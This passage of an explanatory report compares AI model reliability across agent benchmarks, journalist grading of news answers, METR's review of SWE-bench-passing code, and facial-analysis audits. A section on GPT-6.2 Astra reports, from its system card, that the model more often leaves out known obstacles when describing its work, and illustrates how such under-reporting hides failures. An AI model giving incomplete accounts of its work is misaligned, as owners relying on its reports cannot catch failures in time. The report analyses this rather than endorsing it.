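| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.4% → 90.7% | 61.9% → 81.4% | 16.5% → 9.3% |
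| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 88.7% → 75.3% | 73.2% → 54.6% | 15.5% → 20.7% |

Newer models are not always more reliable. OpenAI's newer model succeeded on every attempt at many more tasks than its predecessor did, but the number of tasks it solved at least once hardly rose. Anthropic's newer model, Fable, improved on both measures, although the organisers had removed scenarios it refused to discuss, which may have helped it a little. Moonshot's newer Kimi model got worse on both.

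None of these comparisons shows why a model became more reliable. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, of a Qwen model before and after further reinforcement learning. The average success rate and the estimated rate of repeated success both rose, while the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the training mainly taught the model to do reliably what it could already do sometimes.

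### Why the studies disagree

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Both of the more encouraging studies give an agent a fixed set of data and no internet access, and grade it against a definite answer. A GAIA question also has a definite answer, but the agent may have to find it on the open web, where one search can turn up a good source and another can turn up nothing useful. The Princeton results fit this explanation, because reliability improved more on τ-bench, which has a fixed database and a written policy, than on GAIA.

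The models differ as well. The newest OpenAI model in the Princeton study was GPT-5.5, which was also unsteady on CausalDS, where the later GPT-6 models did best. Running GPT-6 Astra through the Princeton tests would be a fairly simple way to find out how much this matters. If it were still unsteady on GAIA, the difference in tasks would be the more likely explanation.

The harness could be a third cause. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and concede that another might have given different results. In Nadgir and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 got 94.9% of the tasks right with the Codex harness and 51.3% with another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined nine agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their rankings would hold up. Rankings of a model together with its harness scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the models alone scored between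 0.148 and 0.841, because a model that does well with one harness may do badly with another.

Finally, the studies measure different parts of reliability. Repeated success is one, and the CausalDS results show that Astra is weak in another. When the task was to give a range that should contain the true figure, Astra's worst attempts got much worse as the number of attempts grew. All 12 models' ranges missed the true figure more often than the intended 5% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the range had the right centre but was too narrow, so the models had estimated well but were overconfident. An analyst could consistently get right answers from Astra and still be misled about how much to rely on each one.

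### What journalists found in news answers

Benchmarks rarely show how well assistants answer the questions people ask them every day. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, asked journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

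They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as a claim that the cited article didn't support, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including out-of-date information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

Google's models led several factuality tests at around the same time. The two results are compatible because the journalists used the free versions of the assistants, and a short-answer test such as SimpleQA doesn't check whether a cited article supports the answer. But a high factuality score is little evidence that an assistant's links will support its answers.

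The BBC had done a similar study a few months earlier and found significant problems in 51% of answers. In its part of the larger study, the figure was 37%. This is an improvement for readers if the two rounds were equally difficult, but the questions were different, which may explain some of the change. The comparison also can't show whether the companies had improved their models, their search tools or only the way the assistants display sources. All the answers date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

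### Code that passes the tests

Code can pass every test and still not be good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, asked people who maintain open-source projects to review repairs that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests.

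Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them human repairs that the projects had accepted, and measured how often the reviewers rejected those. The gap remained after METR adjusted its results for this. A repair might fix the fault but break something else or ignore the project's conventions, and the tests for one fault can't detect everything a maintainer cares about.

METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. The agents had no chance to revise rejected work in response to comments, as a human programmer would. Their code also dates from mid-2024 to late 2025. Still, anyone using the benchmark score to estimate an agent's finished work would have expected about twice as much as the maintainers would accept.

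### The best score and the less candid report

GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model can become more reliable in one way and less in another. It came first on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of easy questions. But OpenAI reports in its own system card that the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

This matters because people who delegate work often read the agent's report instead of the work itself. Suppose an older agent fails 10% of its tasks and reports 90% of those failures. Its owner will be unaware of a failure in 1% of tasks. If a newer agent fails only 5% of its tasks but reports 60% of those failures, the share of tasks with an unreported failure doubles to 2%. The newer agent completes more tasks and would rank higher on almost any leaderboard, but its owner will discover more failures too late.

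These figures are invented, and OpenAI's finding doesn't show that hidden failures have increased overall. If the newer model fails much less often, it could still have fewer hidden failures. To find out, someone would have to compare agents' reports on ordinary work with what the agents did, and count the failures the reports left out. Google's test can't measure this, since it gives the model no work to report on.

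### Can public testing cause improvement?

Comparing a model with its predecessor can't show that a benchmark caused the improvement, because the company might have made the same changes anyway. The nearest thing to a test of cause comes from an older technology, commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these programs on 1,270 portraits of politicians from African and European countries, and named the companies: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, which makes Face++. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

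Within seven months of the audit, all three companies released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same portraits, along with programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Program | Named in 2018? | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
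| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates about as high as those the named companies had started with. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, their error rates should have been much lower by then. This suggests that the audit and the bad publicity it brought pushed the named companies to fix the problem.

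However, nobody chose at random which companies to name, and there were only two others for comparison, Amazon and Kairos. Without earlier figures for those two, we can't rule out that they had improved just as much from a worse start. Microsoft and IBM may also have cared more about their reputations than other firms, or have had better programs almost ready. And the study can't separate the effect of the test from that of the headlines, so an equally good benchmark that nobody wrote about might have changed nothing.

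The second audit also reused the portraits from the first, so the companies knew what kind of picture to expect. IBM's result shows why an outside check was useful. The company had announced an almost tenfold reduction in errors on a similar set of pictures it had assembled itself, but on the original portraits its error rate for darker-skinned women only halved.

Later tests by NIST, published in December 2019, show that differences between groups persisted in the wider industry. Many of the 189 face-recognition programs tested, which came from 99 developers, wrongly matched photographs of two different people between 10 and 100 times as often for some groups as for others, although some of the most accurate programs had very small differences. These programs decide whether two pictures show the same person rather than guess someone's sex, so NIST's results neither confirm nor refute the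 gains that Raji and Buolamwini measured. But a buyer in 2019 could not have assumed that fixing one well-publicised fault had fixed similar faults in other facial software.
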